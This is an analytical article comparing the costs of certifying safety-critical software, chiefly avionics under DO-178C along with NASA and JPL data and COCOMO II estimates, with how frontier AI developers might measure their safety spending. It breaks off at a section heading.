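# What safety-critical software certification costs suggest about AI safety spending

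## What does a certified software project pay for?

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. It controls aircraft, spacecraft, trains, cars and medical devices. In many of these fields, the maker has to show a regulator, or a body the regulator accredits, that the software is safe enough before anyone may use it. The formal acceptance is called certification. To get it, the maker pays for reviews, tests, audits and a great deal of record-keeping, none of which adds a feature to the product.

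Companies that train large AI models have to decide how much of their budget to spend on safety. The cost of certified software is an obvious place to look for a yardstick, since aircraft makers have been producing certification evidence for more than forty years.

Verification is checking, by review, analysis and testing, that software does what its requirements say. Validation is checking that the requirements describe what people need. Software can pass every verification step and still do the wrong thing if its requirements are wrong. Assurance covers both, along with all the other work that gives justified confidence in a system, such as safety analysis and quality audits.

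Aviation is a useful example because one document, DO-178C, lists the work a certified project pays for. It comes from RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The first edition appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2011. Regulators do not strictly require companies to use it. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the guidance on airborne software from the European regulator, EASA, calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, but a company that uses another method must show that it gives equivalent safety.

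### One function, from hazard to sign-off

Consider the ground spoilers of an airliner, panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. A computer raises them. (Real spoiler logic has more inputs than this simplified version.)

The work starts with safety engineers outside the software team, who list the ways the function could fail and assess how bad each failure would be. Spoilers that stay down after landing lengthen the stopping distance, but if they rise by themselves just short of the runway, the aircraft could crash and kill everyone aboard. The worst outcome determines the software's criticality level, from A (most critical) to E, so this software would probably be Level A. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives flight control computers as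 a typical Level A case. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) puts passenger entertainment at Level E.

The level determines how many objectives, or compliance requirements, the developer must meet. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) tabulates the total number of objectives at each level and the number that concern verification. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks an item must not be the person who wrote it.

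| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Verification objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 43 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, large loss of safety margin | 69 | 41 | 18 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 62 | 34 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin, some extra work for the crew | 26 | 9 | 2 |
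| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Much depends on that first assessment, which DO-178C leaves to a separate safety process. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes two possible mistakes. If engineers grade software as D when its failure could be catastrophic, critical errors are more likely to get in and go uncorrected. If they grade software as A when its failure would have little effect, they spend money unnecessarily.

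Once the level is settled, the team writes five plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. System engineers then give the team a requirement, such as that the spoilers rise when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. The team refines it into high-level requirements and then into low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without asking for more information. "On the ground" might become "the landing gear senses weight, or the wheels are spinning faster than a set speed". Programmers write the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that the aircraft carries.

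Every one of these steps can introduce an error. That is why verification runs alongside all of them, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain, and does not wait for a test phase at the end. For the high-level requirements alone there are seven verification objectives at the top levels. Reviewers must establish that the requirements

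- comply with the system requirements,
- are accurate and consistent,
- suit the target computer,
- lend themselves to verification,
- follow the project's own standards,
- trace back to the system requirements, and
- rest on accurate algorithms.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) includes the sheet one project used to track these seven. Three of them each had sixteen artifacts attached as evidence.

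Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use ordinary inputs, and others use abnormal ones, such as readings from a failed wheel-speed sensor, to see whether the software still responds sensibly. The team also has to show that the software works on the computer it will run on.

The team also maintains traceability, which means two-way links between requirements, code, test cases and test results. An auditor can then trace a line of code to the requirement that justifies it, or a requirement to the test that exercised it. If someone later changes the wheel-speed threshold, the team follows the links, repeats the affected reviews and tests, and records that it did so. Configuration management keeps every version of every item identifiable and recoverable. Quality assurance staff audit whether the team followed its own plans and hold a conformity review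 before release.

According to Ferreira and colleagues, the developer produces the evidence for sign-off, accredited evaluators (called "designated engineering representatives" in the United States) examine it at four stages of the project, and the aviation authority oversees the evaluators. EASA expects the applicant to satisfy every objective for the level, submit a specified set of documents and provide the others on request.

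At the end, the authority has good reason to believe that the software meets its requirements. Holloway and Graydon stress that meeting them makes the software safe only if the separate safety process has put everything necessary into those requirements. If the system engineers had written a dangerous rule for the spoilers, a diligent team could have met all 71 objectives while implementing that rule faithfully.

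### What each level adds

RTCA sells the standard, so most people get the objective counts second-hand, but the counts hold up when checked. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction has, at Level D, two objectives for planning, nine for verification, six for configuration management, two for quality assurance and three for dealings with the certification authority. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists four development objectives at the same level, which brings the total to 26.

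Excluding verification, the table lists 17 objectives at Level D and 28 at each of Levels C, B and A, so between D and A only the step from D to C adds objectives outside verification. That step adds 36 objectives in total, 25 of them for verification. The other 11 require the team to plan more thoroughly, undergo more quality audits and, for the first time, treat low-level requirements and source code as evidence.

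All the objectives added above Level C are verification objectives. Level B adds seven: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether the low-level requirements, architecture and code can be verified, and one on test coverage. Level A adds two more, a stricter coverage test and a check on any machine code that isn't traceable to the source code.

The larger change near the top levels is in who does the checking. According to Holloway and Graydon's list, at Level B a second person takes over ten existing checks on requirements, code and data and two existing coverage checks, and also does the new coverage check. This raises the number of checks done by a second person from 5 to 18. At Level A the number is 30.

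None of this measures cost. The stricter coverage test at Level A is one line in a table but applies to every decision in the program, whereas the conformity review happens once. No one derived the grading from data, either. Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be enough. They recall that the drafting committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and least of all on why each belonged at its level. The scale is experts' judgement of what is proportionate. Assessors also vary somewhat in how they apply it, which may explain some of the differences in effort that applicants report.

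Much of the cost evidence dates from the previous edition, DO-178B, published in 1992. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, the committee aimed to revise it "without raising the bar", because it thought the effort and the resulting confidence were already in balance. The new edition lists a few more objectives at Levels A to C, but the older cost figures should still apply reasonably well.

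### Coverage, with one small decision

Passing every test is weak evidence of quality if the tests left half the code unexercised. Testing every possible input isn't feasible for most programs, and Hayhurst and colleagues note that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality to use instead. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, is a partial substitute.

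The spoiler rule comes down to one decision with three conditions:

*raise the spoilers if armed and (weight on wheels or wheels spinning)*

Four tests are enough to show how the three coverage requirements differ.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
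| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Statement coverage, which applies from Level C upward, requires every statement to run at least once. Test 1 is enough for this, because it makes the program reach the "raise" command. Decision coverage, which applies from Level B upward, requires the decision as a whole to come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 together meet that requirement.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, applies only at Level A. It also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in weight on wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in wheel spin. The result changes within each pair, so all four tests are necessary.

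Suppose a programmer reversed the wheel-speed condition by mistake, so that the program treats stationary wheels as spinning. Tests 1 and 2 still pass, and the code has full decision coverage. Test 3 describes an aircraft in the air on approach, with its spoilers armed and its wheels stationary. It fails because the faulty program raises the spoilers.

For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2 to the power *n*. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. MC/DC is still laborious, because whenever the requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, an engineer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage also cannot reveal a condition that the programmer forgot to write, so finding one takes a test drawn from the requirements.

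### Grades in other industries

Other industries grade software along similar lines, but the labels do not match.

- **SIL:** IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.
- **ASIL:** ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest.
- **IEC 62304 classes:** this standard for medical device software has classes A to C, and C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury.
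- **EAL:** the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, have evaluation assurance levels from 1 to 7, which grade how closely evaluators examine a product rather than how much harm it could do.

The letter A therefore marks the most demanding grade in an aircraft and the least demanding one in a car or a hospital.

### Three measures of the cost

People quote at least three numbers for what certification costs. The verification share is verification and assurance effort divided by total development effort. The cost multiplier is the total cost of a project at one criticality level divided by the cost of the same project at a lower level or without certification. Fees to outside assessors are what the developer pays other organisations to examine its evidence, excluding the developer's own labour in producing it.

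A hypothetical project shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a program would cost $10 million without certification, including $4 million for verification. Certification adds $5 million, all for verification work, of which $300,000 goes to outside assessors. The cost multiplier is 1.5, verification makes up $9 million of the $15 million total, or 60%, and the assessors' fees make up 2%. A reader who mistook the fees for the whole cost of assurance would underestimate it by a factor of 30.

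The first two measures are linked. Let *C* be the cost of the ordinary project, *v* the fraction of it that goes on verification, and *m* the multiplier. The certified project costs *mC*, so certification has added (*m* − 1)*C*. If all of that is verification, total verification effort is *vC* + (*m* − 1)*C*. Dividing by *mC* gives the new share *s*:

*s* = (*v* + *m* − 1) / *m*

With *v* at 0.4, the share rises quickly at first and then hardly at all.

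| Cost multiplier | Verification share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 94% |

Raising the multiplier from 5 to 10 doubles the bill but changes the share by only six percentage points. The share is therefore a poor guide to cost for the most critical systems, because two projects with nearly the same share may have very different budgets.

When a source gives only the share, we can rearrange the formula to find the multiplier, *m* = (1 − *v*) / (1 − *s*). The result depends heavily on how much ordinary projects spend on verification. A share of 60% implies a multiplier of 1.5 if they spend 40%, and 2 if they spend 20%.

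The simple formula's weak point is its assumption that all the added cost is verification. The objective counts make this plausible for the steps from Level C to Level A. It is less plausible for a team starting with no certification, which also has to write plans and detailed requirements that it might otherwise have skipped. If only a fraction *a* of the added cost is verification, the share becomes (*v* + *a*(*m* − 1)) / *m*, which approaches *a*, not 100%, as *m* grows. With *a* at 0.7, a multiplier of 5 gives a share of 64% instead of 88%. The simple formula is therefore best read as giving the maximum share for a given multiplier, or the minimum multiplier for a given share.

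### Safety work at an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Most of its safety spending goes to alignment research, evaluation and safeguards.

Alignment research is work on making models pursue what their developers and users intend. A model learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, rather than having programmers write it line by line from a requirement, so researchers study how to shape the training and how to find out what the model has learned. Evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving its users, and for weak safeguards. Safeguards limit misuse of a deployed model, or harm from it, by filtering requests and answers, monitoring use and restricting who has access.

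A developer may draw on all of this for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from older safety engineering. Holloway and Graydon based their study on the idea that DO-178C contains an unstated argument of the same general kind.

Of these activities, evaluation is the closest to verification. Safeguards are more like protective equipment, which an aircraft maker would count as part of the product. Alignment research has no obvious counterpart in the spoiler project's budget, because programmers already know how to write code that follows a written rule about wheel speed.

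## What share of development effort goes on verification and assurance?

Even in ordinary commercial software, *Software debugging, testing, and verification* (Hailpern and Santhanam, 2002) puts these three activities at 50 to 75% of development cost. Hailpern and Santhanam were IBM researchers writing an overview for the company's journal, so the range is an informed judgement rather than a survey result.

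Many published figures for verification effort also include rework, which is the repair of faults and any earlier work that engineers must redo as a result. Strictly speaking, verification ends when someone finds the fault. Debugging spans both, because it means working out why a program fails and then repairing it. Two sources can therefore report the same number while measuring different things.

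The consultant Capers Jones gives a similar figure in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*. He estimates that the software industry spends about 50 cents of every dollar on finding and fixing bugs. But that dollar covers maintenance as well as development, so his estimate includes work on bugs that users report long after release.

### Civil avionics

The most specific figure for aircraft software comes from *Architecture Models Refinements for Software Development of Critical Real-time Embedded Systems* (Borde, 2019), a thesis for a senior French research qualification. Borde's industrial partners in avionics estimated that rework, validation and verification together make up 70% of the cost of developing software, mostly because of faults introduced early in a project. Borde does not say which companies gave the estimate, which projects they had in mind or how they arrived at it.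 The same partners estimated that software accounts for 70% of the cost of producing a whole system, and expected that share to reach about 90% in 2024.

Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2018), whose Software Engineering Institute does research for the US Department of Defense, give software's share of system development cost as 66% in 2010 and 88% in 2024. They also put rework after unit testing (the testing of individual pieces of code) at about 50% of total system development cost.

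These estimates are probably not independent. If software is 70% of system cost, and 70% of that is rework, validation and verification, then those activities make up 49% of system cost, almost exactly the Carnegie Mellon figure. Borde also thanks Peter Feiler of the Software Engineering Institute for support and feedback. Borde's line counts for several Airbus and Boeing aircraft match those in Ward (2012), *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program*, a presentation from an aerospace consortium that Feiler worked with. Ward credits the Boeing counts to a private email. This doesn't prove that Borde's partners were repeating someone else's number, but it would be unwise to treat the two sources as confirming each other.

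If the two figures do share an origin, the description of what they measure has changed. Carnegie Mellon's 50% covers only rework, while Borde's equivalent also includes validation and verification. Both can be right only if the checking costs almost nothing, which is hard to believe of a process with up to 71 objectives.

An earlier report for the consortium, *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009), states that current practice introduces 70% of faults early in development, and that 80% go unnoticed until integration testing or later, when repair costs at least 16 times as much. Consortium members, including Boeing and Airbus, paid for the institute's work. They had a reason to stress the cost of late discovery, because they wanted to promote a method of finding faults earlier by analysing a model of the aircraft's systems before anyone builds them.

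Ward's presentation gives the same fault percentages and credits them to three works on software in general: a 2002 report for the US standards agency NIST, a 2004 textbook and Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* from 1981. Ward adds that rework and certification dominate development cost, but gives no clear percentage. The 70% in this material is a share of faults and is easily confused with Borde's 70%, which is a share of cost.

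Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that the cockpit electronics maker Rockwell Collins found that certification had, for the first time, cost it more than product development. This is better evidence than a repeated claim because the company was describing its own costs. The article attributes the change to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing integration of cockpits. Rockwell Collins became part of Collins Aerospace in 2018, so the statement probably dates from before then.

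If "product development" excludes certification, then certification made up more than half of the combined cost, and the cost multiplier was above 2. That assumption is very uncertain, because a test written from a requirement could be counted as either product development or certification. The products also include hardware.

Avionics News (2022) attributed most of the cost of an avionics programme to writing requirements, testing, integration, flight testing, documentation and certification. It gave no percentages, and its list includes writing requirements, which by most definitions is development work rather than verification or assurance.

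Borde claims more broadly that for aircraft, trains, cars and some medical equipment, integration, verification and validation take more effort than analysis, design and implementation. But the 70% figure comes only from avionics companies. Applying it to trains, pacemakers or nuclear plant controls would be a guess, because those industries follow different standards and answer to different regulators.

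### Where the NASA percentages come from

NASA should be a better source, because it develops flight software at several centres and pays for all of it. In 2007 its chief engineer's office commissioned a study of why that software was becoming so large and hard to manage. The resulting *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009), which drew on engineers and managers from five centres, states that verification has grown from a small part of development effort to 50%, "or sometimes even 70%".

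That sentence is in an appendix, a literature survey by Cin-Young Lee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lee's sources for it are a 2002 Norwegian conference paper on trends in embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and a 2007 trade column on the design of systems-on-chip (single chips that combine a processor with other components). Quoting it as "NASA's figure" therefore gives the false impression that it is a measurement of NASA's own work.

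A survey of software took its verification share partly from chip design, which is a shaky source. In *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, Albin, of Oracle's research laboratory, complained that hardware teams were choosing their tools with models of bug costs based on 40-year-old software data, from "the era of programming with punch cards". Albin thought the trends in those models somewhat resembled real projects but that the supporting data were lacking.

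Dvorak's main report also reproduces a 2008 call for research proposals in which the US National Science Foundation says that the effort needed to certify systems combining software and physical machinery has risen to "more than half the total system cost". The passage cites no source, so the figure can't be traced further. The agency also had good reason to make the problem sound large in a call for proposals.

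NASA could not easily have produced its own figure. Dvorak found no consistency in how the agency collected software data, even within a single centre, and recommended that centres start collecting it and keep copies of their code for later study. During an earlier attempt at common measures, engineers asked whether managers would use the data to compare centres or to reward and punish people, and nobody had settled whether to count tool-generated code.

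The study is more useful on why testing takes so long. On several spacecraft, a test lasting a few minutes could take up to three hours to prepare, because each time testers had to take the software through steps such as a simulated launch and stopping the spacecraft from tumbling. On another mission, testers couldn't set the software's estimate of the spacecraft's orientation, so each test began with a wait of 20 to 30 minutes while the software calculated it. Bought-in software often came with features the mission didn't need, which the team also had to test in case they interfered with the rest.

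Unnecessarily strict requirements can also raise costs. On one mission, a scientist asked for 99% of the data to arrive, so the software team designed duplicate equipment and fast fault detection, then tested the result. The scientist quickly relaxed the requirement when somebody questioned it, but by then the team had done the work.

### The shares side by side

None of these percentages comes from a strong source, meaning one that added up the hours on named projects by a stated method. Below, "fair" means an estimate from people with broad experience who said what they were counting. "Weak" means the terms or method are unclear, and "very weak" means the number has no source or comes from another field.

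| Field | Source | Share | What it covers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Hailpern and Santhanam, 2002 | 50–75% of development cost | Debugging, testing and verification | Fair: expert judgement |
| Software in general | Jones | About 50% of development and maintenance cost | Finding and fixing bugs | Fair: consultant's estimate |
| Civil avionics | Borde, 2019 | 70% of software development cost | Rework, validation and verification | Weak: unnamed companies, no method |
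| Aviation and similar systems | Carnegie Mellon University, 2018 | About 50% of system development cost | Rework after unit testing | Weak: a line on a slide, probably related to Borde's figure |
| Cockpit electronics | Aviation Week | Over 50% of certification and development combined | Certification, undefined | Weak: one company, unclear terms |
| Spaceflight | Dvorak, 2009 | 50%, sometimes 70%, of development effort | Verification | Very weak: taken from writing on embedded systems and chips |
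| Software combined with machinery | National Science Foundation, quoted by Dvorak | Over 50% of system cost | Certification effort | Very weak: no source |

For certified avionics, this evidence supports an estimate of at most about 50 to 70% of software development cost for verification, assurance and rework combined. Verification and assurance alone must take less, but none of these sources shows how much less. The percentages all date from 2019 or earlier, before AI wrote much code.

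Some verification effort goes to finding and fixing mistakes that better design would have prevented, so a high share isn't necessarily a sign of careful work, either. Dvorak cites a cost model, COCOMO II, in which a project of 100,000 lines is cheapest overall when it spends 21% of its software budget on architecture, the basic structure of the program. Teams that spend much less save money at first but lose it again in rework. AT&T held more than 700 early reviews of software architecture between 1989 and 2000, and reported saving an average of $1 million per project of that size. A company that adopted this practice would probably spend a smaller share of its effort on rework and verification combined, and produce better software.

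### What a line of flight software costs

JPL did once measure the cost of flight software, twenty years before Dvorak's study. For *The Software Product Assurance Metrics Study* (Bush, 1989), a small team interviewed more than 150 people and searched old memos, budgets and failure reports from five projects. The data cover 15 years, about 4.7 million lines of code and $367 million, mostly in 1987 dollars.

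Flight software, which runs on the spacecraft, cost an average of $1,149 per new line, compared with $67 for ground software. Flight teams produced ten lines per person per month. Bush gives 186 for ground teams, although the study's totals work out to 196.

Two of the projects, Voyager and Galileo, had both kinds of software. Dividing Bush's totals for each gives a fairer comparison than the overall average, which includes three projects that supplied only ground software.

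| Project and period | Flight, per line | Ground, per line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, development to launch | $1,339 | $63 | 21 |
| Voyager, launch to Saturn | $1,562 | $33 | 47 |
| Voyager, Saturn to Uranus | $1,085 | $72 | 15 |
| Galileo, before launch | $1,039 | $39 | 27 |
| Average over all five projects | $1,149 | $67 | 17 |

The ratio for Voyager's flight to Saturn is based on only 1,200 lines of flight code, so it deserves little weight. Still, the gap is large in every row, and because it appears within each project, differences between projects in management or bookkeeping can't explain it.

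Bush gives two reasons for the difference. Onboard computers had very little memory, so programmers had to work hard to make the code fit. The software also had to be extremely reliable, which called for more design work, reviews, simulation and testing. Only the second reason has much to do with assurance, and the study does not separate the two, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to assurance. JPL spent the money because a serious failure could end the mission, and neither spacecraft needed a certificate from a regulator.

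The costs also exclude testing of the assembled spacecraft for every project and, for Voyager and Galileo, project management and the separate product assurance staff. These omissions probably lower the flight figures more than the ground figures.

The line counts are a bigger weakness, because Bush's team often had to reconstruct them from engineers' memories. Bush counted 13,950 lines for Voyager and 27,790 for Galileo before launch, while Dvorak later gave about 3,000 and 8,000. Dvorak left out comment lines, and the two may have counted different parts of the software. With Dvorak's counts, the cost per line before launch would be nearly five times as high for Voyager and about three and a half times as high for Galileo.

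The modern figures for aircraft are estimates. Feiler and colleagues projected that an airliner's software would reach 27 million lines and cost more than $10 billion, or at least $370 a line. Ward's presentation shows that the cost came from COCOMO II, not from manufacturers' accounts. In *About SAVI*, the same consortium, AVSI, reports that the F-35 fighter has about 175 times as many lines of code as the older F-16 and required an estimated 300 times the development effort, or about 1.7 times as much per line.

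The consortium takes this as a sign that larger programs cost more per line. If so, the gap at JPL is more striking, because the ground programs cost far less per line than the flight programs despite being much larger.

Software reuse makes development effort harder to estimate for newer spacecraft. Dvorak found that teams adapting software from an earlier mission often examined and changed almost every line, so they saved less than they had hoped. Mikaelian (2025) uses the software of JPL's Europa Clipper spacecraft to estimate what inheriting code can save.

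### Similar shares, very different bills

Ordinary software firms spend 50 to 75% of development cost on finding and fixing faults, and avionics firms spend perhaps 70% on much the same activities. JPL's figures suggest that certification is expensive, with reliable flight code costing at least fifteen times as much per line as ground code, even though the similar percentages alone would imply that it costs almost nothing.

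Both can be true if all development costs rise together. To illustrate, we can use JPL's average costs and assume that verification and rework make up half the cost of a line of ground software and 70% of the cost of a line of flight software.

| | Ground line | Flight line | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and rework | $34 | $804 | 24 times |
| Everything else | $34 | $345 | 10 times |
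| Total (rounded) | $67 | $1,149 | 17 times |
| Share on verification and rework | 50% | 70% | |

In this example, verification's share of the cost rises by only 20 percentage points, while spending on verification grows 24-fold. If all the extra cost had gone on verification, its share would be 97%, far above any in these sources. About 71% of the added cost goes on verification and rework, and the rest goes on work such as writing more detailed requirements and fitting the code into a small computer.

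An ordinary software project tests mainly to find faults. When a test fails, a programmer fixes the code and runs the test again, and the team stops when new faults become rare or the release date arrives. A certified project does all this, but it also has to pay for producing evidence that dangerous faults are absent.

If a team wrote a perfect program at the first attempt, a certified project would save little beyond its rework, whereas an ordinary project would save most of its debugging budget. The spoiler team would still have to do all the testing, checking and tracing that Level A requires, and the company would still have to pay for the records.

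Developers keep all these records because testing, as Dvorak puts it, "can only show the presence of defects, not their absence". Traceability and coverage can't prove that no defects remain either, but they show where the testing was limited.

Finding the last faults is expensive too. Jones reports that most forms of testing remove fewer than 35% of the bugs present. If each round of testing removed 35% of the remaining bugs, it would take five rounds to remove 88% and eleven to remove 99%. Real testing does worse because different rounds tend to miss the same bugs. Jones finds that all tests together seldom remove more than 85%. A project that needs to remove well over 85% has to add other methods, such as formal reviews and mathematical analysis.

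An AI developer could therefore match the avionics percentage without doing comparable work. Ordinary software companies already spend half or more of their development budgets on testing and fixing bugs, and an AI developer that counted all such work as safety spending could report a similar share. To compare it with a certified project, we would need to know how much of that money went toward evidence that the model was safe.

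## How does the cost rise as software becomes more critical?

One well-known estimate implies that Level A software costs about six times as much as Level D, while another implies about 1.5 times as much. Neither comes with the project records behind it, which is normal in this field. *Toyota's Expensive Software* (2014), a column for embedded software engineers, describes the data as "sparse and proprietary". In *Safe Software* (2011), Wong, Demel and colleagues found plenty of safety standards but no consensus on how to achieve safety assurance cost-effectively.

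### Lines of code per day

The higher estimate comes from a 2009 Rockwell Collins report for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. The report examined the cost of certifying a future generation of aircraft radios. It lists, as industry experience, how many lines of code developers produce per day at each level of DO-178B. The figures presumably cover the whole job, including days spent reviewing or testing, which lower the average.

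If a working day costs the same at every level, the cost of a line rises in proportion as the daily output falls.

| Level | Lines per day | Midpoint | Cost per line, relative to Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25–64 | 44.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 15–40 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 8–20 | 14 | 3.2 |
| A | 3–12 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The rise is sixfold at the midpoints of the ranges, but 8.3-fold at the slow ends and 5.3-fold at the fast ends. Neighbouring ranges also overlap, so a fast Level A team produces more lines a day (12) than a slow Level B team (8).

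One real project allows a check on the Level A row. Between 2013 and 2017 a Brazilian company spent 270,560 hours on flight control software of about 170,000 lines, which met every Level A objective. With eight-hour days, that is five lines a day, well inside the range. (An American supplier wrote part of the software. If the line count includes the supplier's code but the hours don't include its work, the true rate was lower.)

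JPL's flight software teams produced only ten lines of code per person per month, although line counts from different decades and kinds of machine are hard to compare.

The Rockwell Collins report also gives percentage cost increases between levels, which are smaller than those in the table above. *What is the Development Effort?*, an article by the Swiss engineering consultancy Solcept that collects such figures, lists them as 54% from Level D to C and 43% from C to B. Together they make Level B 2.2 times as expensive as Level D, compared with 3.2 times in the table. Solcept adds that the report relies partly on "industry averages" of unknown source.

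### Hilderman's smaller steps

The lower estimate comes from Vance Hilderman of AFuzion, a consultancy that helps companies through certification. Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* calls the expense of DO-178C a popular myth. Hilderman estimates that Level D costs 15% more than good financial or consumer software, and that Level C costs 35% more than Level D. According to Solcept, Hilderman puts the increase from Level C to Level B at 10%. Hilderman calls the step from Level B to Level A "quite minor".

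Multiplying these steps together makes Level B about 1.7 times as expensive as the ordinary software and 1.5 times as expensive as Level D. Level A would cost only slightly more than Level B. These figures roughly agree with an earlier estimate by Hilderman for DO-178B, quoted in *Toyota's Expensive Software*, that put the cost of Level A 65% above that of Level E. Hilderman's estimate was based on some 150 avionics programmes.

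Hilderman's overall estimate, that DO-178C adds 25 to 40% to initial software engineering costs, is harder to reconcile with the figures for each level. Level D adds 15% and Level C already adds 55%, so no single level falls in that range. A mix of Level D and Level C work could average 25 to 40%.

The argument that Level B costs little more than Level C is that Level C already requires most of the work. Level C includes tests of the low-level requirements, and Hilderman estimates that these exercise 80 to 90% or more of the branches in the code, so decision coverage needs few extra tests. Hilderman adds that good software companies already use independent reviewers and keep tight control of their files.

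The point about coverage is plausible, although the remaining branches are likely to be the awkward ones, where an engineer has to work out why no test reached them. The point about reviewers is weaker, because a second person's time costs money even if the company was already paying for it. Hilderman has only moved that cost into the baseline.

*Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (Hilderman, 2014), a conference paper, presents much the same case. Its data come from dozens of "gap analyses", in which a consultant spends two to four weeks comparing a company's existing process with what DO-178C requires. A gap analysis is a good way to find missing work, but it doesn't record how many hours the company later spent on that work.

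### Where the biggest step falls

| Estimate | D to C | C to B | B to A | D to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins, lines per day | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Rockwell Collins, percentage steps | 1.54 | 1.43 | no figure | at least 2.2 |
| Hilderman | 1.35 | 1.10 | "quite minor" | about 1.5 |

Hilderman's figures and the Rockwell Collins percentages both show the largest cost increase from Level D to Level C, where DO-178C also adds the most objectives. Hilderman attributes the 35% increase to low-level testing, statement coverage, checks against written standards, and stricter reviews and file control.

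In the lines-per-day figures, the largest step is from C to B, where a second person takes over many of the checks and decision coverage begins. But this result depends on which values in the ranges are used. At the slow ends, the step from B to A is the largest, at 2.7, and the most likely cause would then be MC/DC.

The evidence slightly favours the step from D to C, since both estimates that compare levels directly support it. The lines-per-day figures come from whatever software companies were writing at each level, so they also reflect differences between the programs.

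### COCOMO II

COCOMO II, the cost model behind the projected price of airliner software, offers a way to separate those differences. Its designers fitted it to records from a large number of past projects. In simplified form:

*effort* = 2.94 × *size*^*E* × (the product of 17 multipliers)

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. The exponent *E* depends on how the project is organised and is usually a little above 1, so larger programs take more effort per line. Each multiplier adjusts for one feature of the project, such as the programmers' skill, and equals 1 when that feature is ordinary.

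One of the 17 is for reliability. The USC Center for Software Engineering (2000), which maintained the model, defines it by the harm a failure would cause.

| Rating | Effect of a failure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Slight inconvenience | 0.82 |
| Low | Small losses, easily recovered | 0.92 |
| Nominal | Moderate losses, easily recovered | 1.00 |
| High | High financial loss | 1.10 |
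| Very high | Risk to human life | 1.26 |

Software whose failure could kill someone takes 26% more effort than nominal software, and 54% more than software whose failure is a slight inconvenience. The largest step, about 15%, is from software whose failure risks financial loss to software whose failure risks lives.

These numbers have a better basis than the consultants' percentages, but they measure something narrower. The scale stops at "risk to human life", so a fault that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could bring down an airliner. The scale therefore can't show how much the cost rises from Level B to Level A. The multiplier also assumes that everything else about the project stays the same, which isn't true of a certified project.

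In the Brazilian flight control project, other factors raised the estimated effort along with reliability. When the company planned the project with COCOMO II, its engineers chose multipliers of 1.26 for reliability, 1.34 for complexity, 1.23 for documentation (a level the manual describes as "very excessive for life-cycle needs") and 1.11 for a limit on processor time. Together, these multiply the estimated effort by 2.3. Good programmers, low staff turnover and modern tools brought the overall factor down to about 1.8.

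COCOMO II predicted 1,257 person-months, but the project took 1,780, or 42% more. The company's published account gives the error as 40%, but its stated formula, which divides the difference by the actual effort, gives 29%. The account suggests that the model leaves out the reviews, coverage analysis and independent checking that Level A requires.

A simpler explanation for most of the overrun is that the engineers expected to write 140,000 lines of code and wrote 170,000. With the correct size, the same formula predicts about 1,560 person-months, and the overrun shrinks to 14%. The engineers had also chosen a multiplier of 1.14 for a tight schedule, which the prediction of 1,257 person-months leaves out. Including that multiplier raises the corrected prediction to 1,778, almost exactly the actual effort. The close match is partly luck, because the project took 54 months instead of the planned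 31, and it's doubtful that the tight-schedule multiplier should apply. Still, one overrun is weak evidence that the model can't handle certified software, and its predictions may be reasonably accurate if the engineers adjust every multiplier that certification affects.

### Why the estimates disagree

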